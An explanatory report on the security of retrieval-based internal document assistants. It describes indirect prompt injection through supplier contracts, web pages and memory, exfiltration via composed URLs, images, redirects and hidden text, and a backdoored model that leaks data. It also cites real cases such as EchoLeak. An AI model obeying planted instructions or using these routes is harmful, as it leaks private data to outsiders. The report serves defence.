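# Internal document assistants and outside content: when private question answering is safe

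## How document assistants work and what a data leak requires

An internal document assistant is software that answers employees' questions from their organisation's own files. When an employee asks how much notice the office lease requires, the software searches contracts, policies, mail and support tickets for relevant passages, and a large language model (a program trained to continue text) writes an answer from them. The assistant's corpus is everything the software can search. The organisation does not need to train a model on its files, and a new file becomes usable once the software has indexed it.

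The safety of a document assistant depends a good deal on who wrote the files it reads. If staff wrote all of them, the familiar danger is that an employee gets an answer drawn from a document they had no right to open. But organisations also hold text written by suppliers, customers, job applicants and anyone else who emails them. This outside content can contain sentences worded as instructions, and the model may follow them while it has private material in its input. Designers and researchers disagree on the remedy. Some would keep outside content out of the corpus, and some would close the routes by which data can leave. Others would limit what the assistant reads, make the model more resistant to planted instructions, or record the origin of every passage and enforce rules based on it. Each remedy interrupts the same sequence of steps at a different point, so this section begins with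 those steps.

### From question to answer

A team at Facebook AI Research introduced the method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in 2020. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 152 papers, divides it into three modules: one builds an index, one retrieves passages and one generates the answer.

Software builds the index before anyone asks a question. It first cuts each document into chunks. Chunk size is a compromise, since a large chunk buries its main point and a small one can lose the sense of the passage. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that chunks with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. A database stores the vectors with pointers to the original text.

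When an employee asks something, the embedding model converts the question into a vector too, and the retriever compares it with the stored ones. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a chunk vector d,

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖),

which equals 1 when the two point in the same direction and falls towards 0 as they have less in common. The retriever keeps the best-scoring chunks, a second model called a reranker compares them more closely with the question, and the top k survive, where k is a small number that the designer sets. In this basic form nothing in the score depends on who wrote the chunk. A supplier's paragraph about payment terms competes on equal footing with a paragraph by the finance department.

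Finally, the software combines the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the retrieved chunks and the employee's question into one prompt, which it passes to the model as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). The model produces its answer one token at a time. In the simplest design, the software only shows the employee this answer as text. Many designs also let the model call tools, which can send an email, open a link or write a file.

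To succeed against this pipeline, an attack that plants false answers must meet two conditions, according to Mu and colleagues. The planted text must lie close enough to a likely question for the retriever to return it, and once in the prompt it must change what the model produces. An attack that plants instructions must meet the same conditions. The attacker can do all the work in advance. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) point out that the attacker needs access only to a legitimate channel that feeds the assistant, such as support tickets or product reviews, and not to the assistant itself. They add that one poisoned document then affects every user whose question retrieves it.

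### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The software engineer Simon Willison coined the term prompt injection in 2022, after SQL injection, an older attack on websites. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for a name or a date, and the database executes it. Engineers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so the database can never run the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in the centre's December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and no part of its prompt is reserved for data. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text that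 orders the system to approve the application, and the model may act on the order.

The CV is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction is inside content that the model processes for someone else. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to describe the attack. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues showed that it could be anyone able to place text where an application would retrieve it, and they demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on test applications built on GPT-4. In one case, Bing Chat's browser sidebar followed instructions on a web page that were invisible to the human reader. They also identified the case that matters for document assistants, in which an attacker poisons the personal files or documentation that a model searches. The models they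 attacked are long out of date, so their results are weak evidence of how often an attack works now, but the design they criticised, which puts retrieved text and instructions in one prompt, is still standard.

Developers try to mark the difference with role tags, which label each stretch of a model's input as system prompt, user message or tool output (material fetched from elsewhere). Models are trained to follow instructions in the first two and to treat the third only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags have this effect inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of web text in five different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were the same for every tag, the probe could learn only from the tags' effect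 on the activations. They then took 200 real conversations, relabelled the text that users had typed as tool output, and applied the probe. If the tags determined how the model represented the text's role, the probe would have classified this text as tool output. Instead, in all four models, it gave user text a probability of 76 to 88 per cent and tool output no more than 20 per cent.

To test whether this affects behaviour, Ye and colleagues hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarise. They varied only the wording around the command, using 212 templates, some of which claimed that the text came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2 per cent of the time where the command registered least as user text and 70 per cent where it registered most. The wording and the probe's reading changed together, so some other feature of the wording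 could account for part of the effect, although the relation also held among templates that all claimed to be the user. The four probed models have between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and the team has not probed larger ones. The account of the mechanism is still persuasive, and it implies that a document assistant may give a sentence in a supplier's file some of an employee's authority if it is phrased like an employee's request.

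Could better training remove the confusion altogether? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no training can guarantee it in a model that processes trusted and untrusted text through the same internal representations. Suppose an ideal observer sees one internal vector and has to guess whether trusted or untrusted text produced it, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can achieve is

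P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors lie, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses, and only at exactly 1 does the error vanish. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "you" and "should" enter the model as the same vectors whether they stand in a system prompt or in a contract. Deeper in the model, where the surrounding text has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it. Their second step is that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can encode the same content in endless ways.

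The result comes from a preprint by independent researchers and depends on that assumption. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible for the models they probed. The result covers decisions the model makes itself and explicitly excludes systems in which a separate program decides whether to send an email or run a tool.

An assistant can have a low failure rate even if it is impossible to guarantee that it will never fail. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) distinguishes the presence of an injection, which means only that the input contains a planted instruction, from a successful attack, in which the model follows that instruction. People often confuse the two, but models ignore many planted instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering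 measures, but not as a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable". David C is more pessimistic and thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way engineers mitigated SQL injection.

### What theft requires

Obeying a planted instruction does not by itself leak data. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that must all hold for a leak: the system has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content, and it can communicate externally. An attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted content to get instructions into the system, and external communication to receive the data.

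The last condition is easier to meet than it sounds. Sending email meets it, but Willison also counts any web request, including one that loads an image, and even a link that the user has to click. A web address can contain arbitrary text, so a request to the attacker's server delivers whatever the model wrote into the address. This transfer is called exfiltration, and each route for it is an outbound channel. Willison lists fourteen cases between April 2023 and February 2025 in products such as ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, and reports that vendors mostly fixed them by closing the channel. EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that Willison (2025) discusses in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, also met all three conditions. He writes that an attacker can "easily" trick a system with this combination, but how easily depends on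 the model, and the conditions establish only that theft is possible.

In October 2025 Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also borrows from a 2019 guideline for Google's Chromium browser, which Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, had reproduced a few months earlier. The Chromium rule allows programmers to combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta's version applies to AI agents and names these properties:

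- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a session. A session is one run of the model with a single context window, which is the text the model holds at one time. If a task needs all three properties in one session, Meta requires supervision, either by a human who approves actions or through another reliable check. The letters also serve as shorthand for an assistant's configuration, so AB means an assistant that takes in untrusted text and private data but cannot freely act or send data.

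Meta illustrates the rule with an imagined Email-Bot that manages a user's inbox. A spam message instructs the bot to collect the inbox's contents and forward them. In a BC configuration, the bot processes mail only from trusted senders, so the instruction never reaches the model. In an AC configuration, it works in a test environment with no real mail to steal. In an AB configuration, it reads all mail but can send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The AB case shows that Meta accepts sufficiently tight control of a property in place of its complete removal.

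The rule is usable because it applies only within one session, so an agent may change configuration when it starts a new one. Meta even allows a change mid-session in some cases. For instance, an agent may browse the web first and then gain access to internal systems after permanently losing its ability to communicate. A new session helps only if it carries over no outside content. Greshake and colleagues warned in 2023 that an injection could persist by causing an assistant to copy it into memory. An assistant that loads notes from an earlier session that contained outside content has property A again, regardless of which documents are on its current list.

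Meta says the rule addresses the worst consequences of prompt injection but not lesser ones, such as misinformation in the agent's response. It also does not cover hallucinations, ordinary mistakes or excessive privileges. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta wants the rule to supplement established principles such as least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. Meta also concedes that the rule will suit some attractive uses poorly, such as background processes where stopping to ask a person is disruptive.

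Willison welcomed the rule in November 2025 because his three conditions cover only data theft, while property C also covers harmful changes such as deleted files. But Meta's original diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", and Willison (2025) objected in *New prompt injection papers* that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data, since an attacker who controls the agent can still change things. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers all sensitive systems as well as private data, so an agent without B can act freely only where nothing important is at stake, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule less simple, because a designer must decide which systems are sensitive before knowing whether an agent has B.

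The dispute has little practical effect on document assistants. They exist to work with private documents, so they always have B and never have just A and C. If designers want to follow the rule without supervising the assistant, they have to give up A or C.

### One firm, four versions

A hypothetical firm has 50,000 documents. Staff wrote 45,000 of them, and the other 5,000 are contracts, invoices, tenders and complaints sent in by outsiders. A malicious supplier has planted an instruction among the clauses of one of these contracts. The firm could build its assistant in any of four versions. Version 1 searches only the staff documents and answers in plain text. Version 2 searches the same documents but also has outbound channels, meaning it can send mail and fetch links. Version 3 searches all 50,000 documents without outbound channels, and Version 4 searches all 50,000 with them.

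| Version | Documents searched | Mail and links | Configuration | What the malicious contract could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45,000 by staff | No | B | Nothing: the assistant never retrieves it |
| 2 | 45,000 by staff | Yes | BC | Nothing, as long as no outside text enters by another route |
| 3 | All 50,000 | No | AB | Distort an answer, for example on the supplier's own terms; it has no channel for sending data out |
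| 4 | All 50,000 | Yes | ABC | Cause the model to send private passages to the supplier by mail or inside a web address |

In Version 4, a leak could happen as follows. An employee asks what the firm pays this supplier and when the contract comes up for renewal. The retriever returns a chunk containing both the relevant contract clause and the planted instruction, along with a chunk from an internal memo that gives the highest price the firm would accept. Both chunks go into the same prompt. If the model follows the instruction, it writes the figure from the memo into a web address on the supplier's server and fetches the page. The supplier reads the figure in the server's log, and the employee may see only a normal answer. In this session, the attacker could reach anything the retriever returned for the question, and more if the assistant lets the model run its own searches.

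A retriever selects documents by their similarity to the question, so one bad contract among 50,000 documents will appear regularly when someone asks about its supplier and hardly ever otherwise. If the retriever drew ten documents at random for each question, the contract would turn up once in 5,000 questions. An attacker who wants to reach more employees can write passages to match the questions they commonly ask.

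Version 2 remains a BC assistant only if the pages it fetches never reach the model, or if it can fetch only pages that the firm's own staff wrote. If the model reads any other fetched page, it takes in outside content, and the BC assistant becomes an ABC assistant in the middle of a session.

Versions 2 and 3 both satisfy the Rule of Two, but they restrict the assistant in different ways. Under Version 2, the assistant cannot answer from a tenth of the files, including every contract a supplier drafted, which may be what the purchasing department asks about. Under Version 3, it can answer from all the files, but an employee has to send each mail and open each page by hand. The rule also permits Version 4 if a person approves what the assistant does, but the approval must cover every channel. If an employee checks each outgoing mail but the assistant fetches links unsupervised, data can still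 leak to the supplier through those links.

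## The view that outside content should be kept out of the corpus

A firm that builds Version 2 leaves a tenth of its files out of the corpus so that its assistant can send mail and fetch trusted pages without a person approving each step. The argument for this is that no model reliably ignores planted instructions, so the surest protection is to keep them out of the prompt. The firm then does not need to know how often attacks on its model succeed, or to measure this again each time the vendor replaces the model.

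A rule about authorship also avoids a weakness of filters that look for malicious wording. David C warns against blocking known bad phrases because attackers can reword them, but rewording doesn't get around a rule based on who wrote the text. David C also passes on a principle from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes a party's text, its privileges should drop to those of that party. By that standard, an assistant that reads a supplier's contract should be able to do only the very little that the supplier could do, while one that reads only staff text can keep an employee's privileges.

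Meta applies the same reasoning to an imagined agent that writes and runs code across a company's internal systems and can change some live systems. The developers want it to work at scale, so they cannot have a person approve every change. Instead, they restrict its input by using "author-lineage" to filter every data source that enters the context window, and people review documents that the filter blocked by mistake. Meta gives no figures on how well such a filter works.

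A master's thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026), provides some measured evidence for this view. He planted documents containing false claims in an assistant that answers from UK government guidance. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 22 of 150 questions. He then added a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash of each (a short code that changes if the file changes), and blocked text chunks that came from unlisted documents. The success rate fell to 2.3 per cent, and the assistant still answered every question, 85.7 per cent of them correctly. Adding two further defences reduced the success rate to zero, but only because the assistant then refused four questions in five. The thesis tested false facts on a single system, not instructions to steal data. However, the manifest works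 by keeping unapproved text out of the prompt, which would also keep out any instructions in that text.

### Sorting documents by author

A file's folder does not reliably show who wrote it. The folder for a building project may hold staff plans next to a contractor's quotes, and when an employee saves a supplier's attachment there, the file system may record the employee as its creator. Meta does not define author lineage, but the term most naturally means a record of everyone whose words are in a document, including people whose text someone else pasted in. Software can draft this record from evidence the firm already has, such as the mailbox or upload form a file came through and the accounts in its edit history.

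Many documents will have no clear record, and the filter should block any it is unsure about. Employees may miss an answer until someone releases a wrongly blocked staff document, but a wrongly admitted supplier's contract may give an outsider control of an assistant that can send mail. If the filter wrongly blocked 2 per cent of the example firm's 45,000 staff documents, people would have 900 to review, and they could start with the ones colleagues ask for. Reviewers should decide only who wrote the text. A reviewer who releases a supplier's file because it looks harmless has gone back to judging content, and may miss text that is invisible on the page.

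The filter also has to run early enough. LightRAG, the open-source system that He used, builds a graph of entities and relations when it indexes documents. It gives them short descriptions merged from several sources, without recording which documents the descriptions came from. He's filter withheld the planted chunks, but every attack that still succeeded came through the descriptions. A genuine amendment that He deliberately left off the manifest also got past the filter this way, and its wording reached the prompt in 14 of the 16 cases He could measure. He concludes that an organisation must enforce the list before indexing. The same should hold for any assistant whose index contains summaries as well as original text.

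Checking first delays new documents. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, measured the delay in a store that takes in documents continuously. One policy hid each document until a verifier had approved it, and harmless documents then took 6.3 seconds to become searchable. Under the other policy, documents became searchable within 3 milliseconds, and the software hid any that the verifier had not approved by a deadline. The second policy limits exposure as follows:

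E ≤ T + δ,

where E is the time an unverified document stays searchable, T is the deadline, and δ is the delay before the search software stops returning a hidden document. With an overloaded verifier, the deadline cut the median number of poisoned retrievals from 34 to 7. For Version 2 that is still seven too many, because a single retrieval can be enough for a leak. Staff can usually wait a few seconds for a new memo, so the firm should choose the first policy, although documents that need human review will take much longer.

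Mistakes will still occur, and the firm needs a way to undo them. Xu and colleagues store the source, version and batch of each document with its vectors. If an operator learns that a source is compromised, the software can stop returning anything from it without rebuilding the index. Copies may survive in backups, so the operator must also record the withdrawal and reapply it whenever someone restores a backup.

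An author check cannot detect a dishonest author with valid credentials, as *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) proves. If an insider changes a figure in a document and signs the new version, the software finds the signature valid and admits the file, so the attack succeeds as often as it would with no defence. An outsider who has stolen an employee's account can do the same. The firm needs other controls for both cases, such as account security and a second person's approval for changes to important documents.

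The software can keep blocked files searchable by putting them in a separate index that the Version 2 assistant has no permission to query. Ranking received files lower would not be enough, because one of them would still come first whenever no staff document matched the question.

### Who counts as an outside author

A passage is outside content if someone the organisation does not control wrote any of it, regardless of who saved the file or where it is stored. Ordinary office work produces many documents containing words that the person who saved the file did not write.

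When an employee pastes a supplier's clause into a memo, the clause is still the supplier's text, and it may include hidden text the employee never saw. Software that labels the origin of each passage can leave out the clause and admit the rest of the memo, but software that labels only whole files has to block the entire memo. If the employee instead explains the clause in their own words, the explanation is inside content. It may repeat a false claim by the supplier, but it is unlikely to reproduce a command aimed at a language model.

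The firm's own software produces the transcript of a customer call, but much of the text is the customer's words, which could include an instruction to the assistant. If the transcript names the speakers, the software can remove the customer's turns, though the rest may make little sense. The edit history of a file co-edited with a partner company may show which account typed each sentence, but it is safer to treat the whole file as outside content because the partner can change it at any time. A manifest that records a hash of each approved file helps, because a later edit changes the hash and the file then needs fresh approval.

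Text from another AI system is the hardest case, because its status depends on what that system had read. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, study agents that save notes for later sessions. An attacker places material in untrusted sources and waits for the agent to summarise it and save the summary under its own name. A digital signature doesn't expose the attack, because it proves only that the agent wrote the note. *MemLineage* therefore stores each note's writer, its trust level and the entries it draws on, with a weight for each entry's influence. A note inherits the untrusted label if every link in the chain back to an outside source has a weight above a set threshold. In scripted tests, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack, and the version with lineage records stopped all three.

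The weights are estimates, and errors build up over a chain of summaries. In one simulation the estimated weight of the K-th link was

w = 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1),

which is 0.9 for the first link but only about 0.22 for the fifth. A threshold of 0.3 would work for a single summary and lose the label by the fifth. For five links Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold no higher than 0.10. A firm can avoid the estimates with a blunter rule, under which any AI-written text counts as outside content if the system had any outside content in its prompt. This will block many harmless summaries, but it cannot lose the label as long as the firm knows what was in each prompt.

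Tracing software may help where nobody recorded the text's origin. *LMLineage* (2026) reports tracing agents' text to its sources sentence by sentence, in seconds per turn and without access to the model's internals. This may work better on the pasted clause than on the summary, which keeps little of the original wording.

### What current products can restrict

Microsoft and Glean both sell document assistants, but only Microsoft documents a rule based on whether the author is external, and the rule covers only mail. Microsoft's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (2026) announces it as a data loss prevention (DLP) setting. The setting is off by default, but once an administrator turns it on, Copilot stops citing, summarising or answering from mail sent by external domains. It has been in preview since June 2026, and Microsoft has postponed its general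 release from January to June 2027. According to Microsoft's roadmap entry, the setting also covers agents built in Copilot Studio and published to Microsoft 365 Copilot.

The software compares the sender's domain with the organisation's own domains and, according to Microsoft's documentation, does not inspect the message body. If a colleague forwards a customer's message, the rule would presumably treat it as internal. Copilot also still uses files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file stores. Microsoft describes both as trusted internal sources, though a supplier may have written some of the files.

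Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026) describes a test of the setting in which a message from Google stayed in the inbox but Copilot could no longer find it. The rule also applies to mail that arrived before the administrator turned it on, so the same question can get a different answer afterwards. Mail from a sister company counts as external if that company has its own Microsoft 365 tenant (a separate account with Microsoft), even if the tenants are formally linked. The article predicts complaints when Copilot can no longer use partners' mail, and suggests using administrative units to apply the rule only to likely targets such as executives. But Microsoft states that Copilot policies do not support those units.

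The default setting matters because many organisations will never change it. Microsoft had already announced a similar control in April 2025, in *Controls for XPIA risk from external emails in Copilot Chat*. *EchoLeak*, Aim Labs' page about the attack on Copilot, says organisations could configure the assistant to ignore external mail, but Aim Labs still considers it very likely that most were at risk because of Copilot's default configuration.

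A firm can build its own author rule for files from sensitivity labels, the tags Microsoft customers use to mark confidential documents. Microsoft lets administrators block Copilot from processing SharePoint and OneDrive files with a chosen label, although an answer may still cite a blocked file. The firm could create a label for received files and apply it by default to the library where they arrive. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Stopping Copilot Access to SharePoint Online Sites and Document Libraries* (2024) recommended labels partly because they persist in generated documents, as an origin label must. The label rule does not cover calendar invites or mail sent before 2025. Data loss prevention (DLP) also cannot scan files that an employee uploads directly into a prompt, so a supplier's contract could still enter a session.

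Glean's *Restrict LLM Access to Content* lists rules for whole data sources, directories, folders and single documents. Administrators can exclude chosen content or restrict the assistant to an approved list. None of these rules refers to a document's author, so a firm would have to move files received from outside into separate folders and rely on staff to file them correctly.

### What the firm gives up

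The assistant may need the 5,000 received documents to answer far more than a tenth of employees' questions. Without them, it cannot say what a supplier owes for late delivery or which fault customers complain about most. It may not even be able to answer the question about the office lease, because landlords often draft leases, which would make the lease a received document.

A missing document can also make an answer wrong. Suppose a staff memo gives a notice period of three months, taken from an early draft, but the signed contract specifies six. Version 2 finds only the memo and answers three months. The assistant should therefore tell employees when it has left out received documents that match their question. Microsoft describes such a message for excluded mail.

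The firm can recover some of the loss by having staff copy the main terms of each received document into a register of their own. At five minutes a document this takes about 417 hours, and staff can use the register to answer only the questions its designers foresaw. Running Version 3 as a second assistant takes less work. An employee asks the second assistant about the contract, reads the answer and writes a request to the first assistant in their own words. But if employees save the second assistant's answers among the staff documents, the supplier's text can enter the first assistant's corpus as an internal note.

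Excluding outside content is therefore a good trade for an assistant that answers questions about leave, expenses and IT, because staff wrote nearly all the useful documents. For purchasing, legal work or customer service, it removes much of what employees need. It also leaves the firm dependent on one filter, since any outside document that gets past it reaches an assistant with every outbound channel open. David C advises designers to rely more on fixed limits to what a system can do than on keeping malicious content away from the model.

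## The view that outbound channels should be closed

Version 3 searches all 50,000 documents but has no outbound channels, a fixed limit of the kind David C recommends. If the model follows the instruction planted in the supplier's contract, it may write the firm's highest price into a web address, but no software requests that address, so the supplier never sees the price.

The main argument for this design is that ordinary software can enforce it. *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* (Microsoft, 2025) distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. Code that refuses every connection to an outside server is deterministic, whereas training a model to ignore planted instructions is probabilistic. Willison calls blocking 99 per cent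 of attacks a failing grade in security, because an attacker can keep trying.

Willison names three conditions for a leak and considers external communication generally the easiest to remove. This is persuasive for a document assistant, since employees can send mail themselves. A firm can also list the ways an assistant might contact a server, but nobody can list every way to word an instruction. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, from trackr.live, makes the same point.

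In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of defence using a small open model, qwen2.5:7b. They put a secret in the model's prompt and asked it to summarise a web page containing an instruction to send the secret to an outside server. Without a defence, the secret left in all 30 runs. A stricter system prompt reduced this to 67 per cent of runs, tags marking the page as untrusted made no difference, and the two together reduced it to 57 per cent. When they restricted the agent's software to a list of permitted domains, the model tried to send the secret in every run, and the software blocked every attempt.

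Thirty runs without a leak would normally be compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent. Here, though, the software clearly prevented leaks by checking each destination against a list of allowed destinations. The attacker's server was not on the list, so the test was an easy one. A stronger model might resist the attacker's instruction more often, although Lan and colleagues suggest that better instruction-following could also make a model more vulnerable. In their larger experiment, with 480 runs, the visible answer looked normal in 95 per cent of successful attacks, so employees would seldom notice a leak.

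Closed channels would help even against a model that an attacker has tampered with. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoored model that sends out private data inside requests that look relevant. Three defences that inspect retrieved text failed to stop it. The paper recommends that future defences restrict outbound requests instead, but it does not test this approach.

### Outbound channels and their controls

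The firm has to close every channel, since an attacker needs only one.

| Channel | How private data gets out | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Images in an answer | The browser requests an image from an address containing the data | Plain text, or images only from permitted sites |
| Links in an answer | The employee clicks, or a chat program fetches a preview | No outside links; previews off |
| Fetches by the provider's servers | The requested address contains the data | Stored copies of pages, or addresses already known to be public |
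| Web searches | The query contains private text | No search alongside private data, or only queries the employee typed |
| Generated files | The file loads a remote image when opened, or takes hidden text to its recipient | Plain formats |
| Code the assistant runs | The program opens a network connection | A sandbox without network access |
| Connected tools | The tool writes where an outsider can read | Read-only tools, or a few fixed operations |
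| Mail | The assistant writes to an outsider, or puts a remote image in an internal message | Fixed recipients and plain text |
| Shared memory | A later session with an open channel reads the saved data | Notes available only to sessions without outbound channels |

Chat windows usually display answers in Markdown, which uses short codes for bold type, links and images. If the software displays plain text, the code for an image appears as ordinary characters and the browser requests nothing. A firm that wants to keep the formatting can clean the output by removing images and outside links before the browser receives the answer. Microsoft's security guidance for its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers, recommends treating all model output as untrusted and cleaning it before display.

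The cleaning software has to recognise every format for an image or link, and EchoLeak succeeded partly because Copilot's filter missed a rarely used format. It also has to finish before the browser displays any of the answer. Otherwise the browser may request an image while the rest of the text is still arriving, which is how trackr.live explains a later attack called SearchLeak.

A content security policy, a list of rules that the web server sends with the page, adds a second barrier. It includes the sites from which the page may load images, and the browser blocks images from anywhere else, even if the cleaning software missed them. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Microsoft used such a policy to stop Bing Chat from leaking data through images in May 2023. A rule about images does not stop an employee from clicking a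 link, so the firm has to deal with links separately.

The same answer may also appear outside the chat window, in programs such as Slack and Telegram that fetch the addresses in a message to show previews. PromptArmor, a security company, points out that a preview makes the same network request as a click, so an assistant that answers in Slack can leak data as soon as it replies. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) passes on the remedy: two settings that turn off previews for messages an application posts.

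### Why permitted addresses can still leak

A list of permitted domains works only if an attacker cannot use any site on it to pass data on. Some sites have a redirect page that forwards visitors to whatever address the request contains. A model following a planted instruction could write a link to such a page that includes the attacker's address and the private text. Software that checks only the first domain would allow the request, and the permitted site would then forward it, with the text, to the attacker's server. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives redirects as one reason why a list of trusted sites is not enough.

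Browsers close this gap by checking the destination of every redirect when they enforce a content security policy. The check fails, however, if the permitted site's own server fetches the supplied address, because the browser then contacts only the permitted site and that site's server contacts the attacker. A permitted site is also unsafe if anyone can open an account there and collect what the assistant uploads.

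Lists also need maintenance. Willison describes a 2025 case in which Salesforce's policy still permitted an expired domain, which security researchers then registered. An internal assistant often needs only a very short list, such as the exact addresses of a logo and some icons on the firm's own server.

A stricter rule bars the software from requesting any address that the model has composed. Meta suggests this for a hypothetical travel assistant that may visit only addresses returned by trusted sources. If the software requires an exact match, the model cannot send out a price by adding it to the end of an address. Anthropic's web fetch tool has a similar rule, but Willison noticed in September 2025 that the tool also accepted addresses in user messages. Many applications paste retrieved documents into those messages, so an address in the supplier's contract could count as permitted.

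OpenAI instead checks whether an address was already public. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses it finds on the web, and ChatGPT automatically fetches only those that match the record exactly. For any other address, the software has the model try a different site or warns the user. An address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain a figure from a private memo. OpenAI aims only to prevent unnoticed leaks through the address itself and does not claim that the page is trustworthy.

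The model can still reveal something by choosing which public address to fetch. If an attacker publishes n pages and sees k fetches in order, the choice of pages can convey at most

k × log₂ n bits.

An attacker with ten pages, one for each digit, could learn a six-digit price from six fetches. Embrace The Red considers this method still viable and suggests that software refuse to fetch the same address twice in a session. The method requires the model to do much more than make a single request, so OpenAI's check should make theft slower and less reliable. Version 3 avoids the problem because it fetches no live pages.

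### Closing the channels beyond the browser

When the provider's servers fetch a page, the request doesn't pass through the firm's network, so the firm's firewall can't block or record it. The researchers who found a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research, which OpenAI has since fixed, said business customers would find such attacks "nearly impossible to detect", The Record reported. The firm therefore depends on the provider's settings, which it could test before connecting private files by asking the assistant to send an invented secret to a server the firm controls.

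A web search, like a page fetch, sends information outside the firm. Willison describes an attack on Notion's agent in which the search tool accepted full web addresses, so the model could use a search to contact the attacker's server. He suggests that Notion refuse addresses in queries. Even then, the search provider could learn something if the model put words from private documents in a query. An employee who needs current information from the web can write the query themselves or use a separate session that has no private data.

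Generated files can leak data when someone opens them, because an office program may request a remote image. An employee may also send a file to the attacker in the normal course of business. If an employee asks for a formatted letter to the supplier, the model could put the highest price the firm will pay in white text at the bottom of the page. Using plain text prevents this, provided the software also removes non-printing characters.

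Code is hard to inspect for leaks because a program can encode data in many ways. A sandbox, a closed environment in which the program runs, makes inspection unnecessary if it has no network access. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that many products leave their sandbox off by default, and that a sandboxed agent with both secrets and internet access can still leak those secrets. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance" because each new capability needs configuring. An assistant that only runs calculations on the firm's own spreadsheets should need less configuring, since it needs no connection.

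A connected tool is an outbound channel if it can write somewhere an outsider can read, such as a support tool that posts replies to customers. Read-only access to the firm's own systems removes this route. If the assistant has to write, McKerchar recommends tools with a fixed set of operations. The model chooses the operation and fills in its parameters, and a separate program builds and sends the network request. The parameters also need limits, because a free-text comment could contain a whole memo, while an order number that must match an existing order can convey very little.

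Some information may still leak even without free text. Microsoft notes that an attacker who can observe whether the assistant has called a tool can learn one bit from that alone. A Microsoft (2025) article on connected tools also warns that a tool may change after a user has approved it and start sending data out, so the firm using the assistant needs to review updates.

The mail server can restrict the assistant to a list of recipients, so the restriction does not depend on the model. The messages still need the same cleaning as answers on a screen. Willison reports that Microsoft's Copilot Cowork let agents send mail to the user's own inbox without approval, and that remote images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them. The assistant should therefore send only plain text, even to listed recipients, and the firm should check that no recipient's mailbox automatically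 forwards mail outside the firm.

Two assistants that seem safe on their own can leak data if they share memory. Version 3 might save a confidential figure in shared notes, and an assistant with outbound channels might later read the notes and send the figure out. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* recommends separating tools that read private memory from those that write to the network, so that a single run cannot freely use both. For Version 3, this would mean that no assistant able to send data out could read its notes.

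### Human approval

The firm may want exceptions, such as letting the assistant reply to suppliers. The Rule of Two allows this under supervision, and Microsoft's guidance for organisations describes asking the user to verify a risky action as "the last line of defense". Developers may have to add this step themselves, because every tool in the Agent Framework runs without approval by default. Microsoft advises developers to require approval for tools that send messages, change data or return sensitive information, especially when the action is irreversible.

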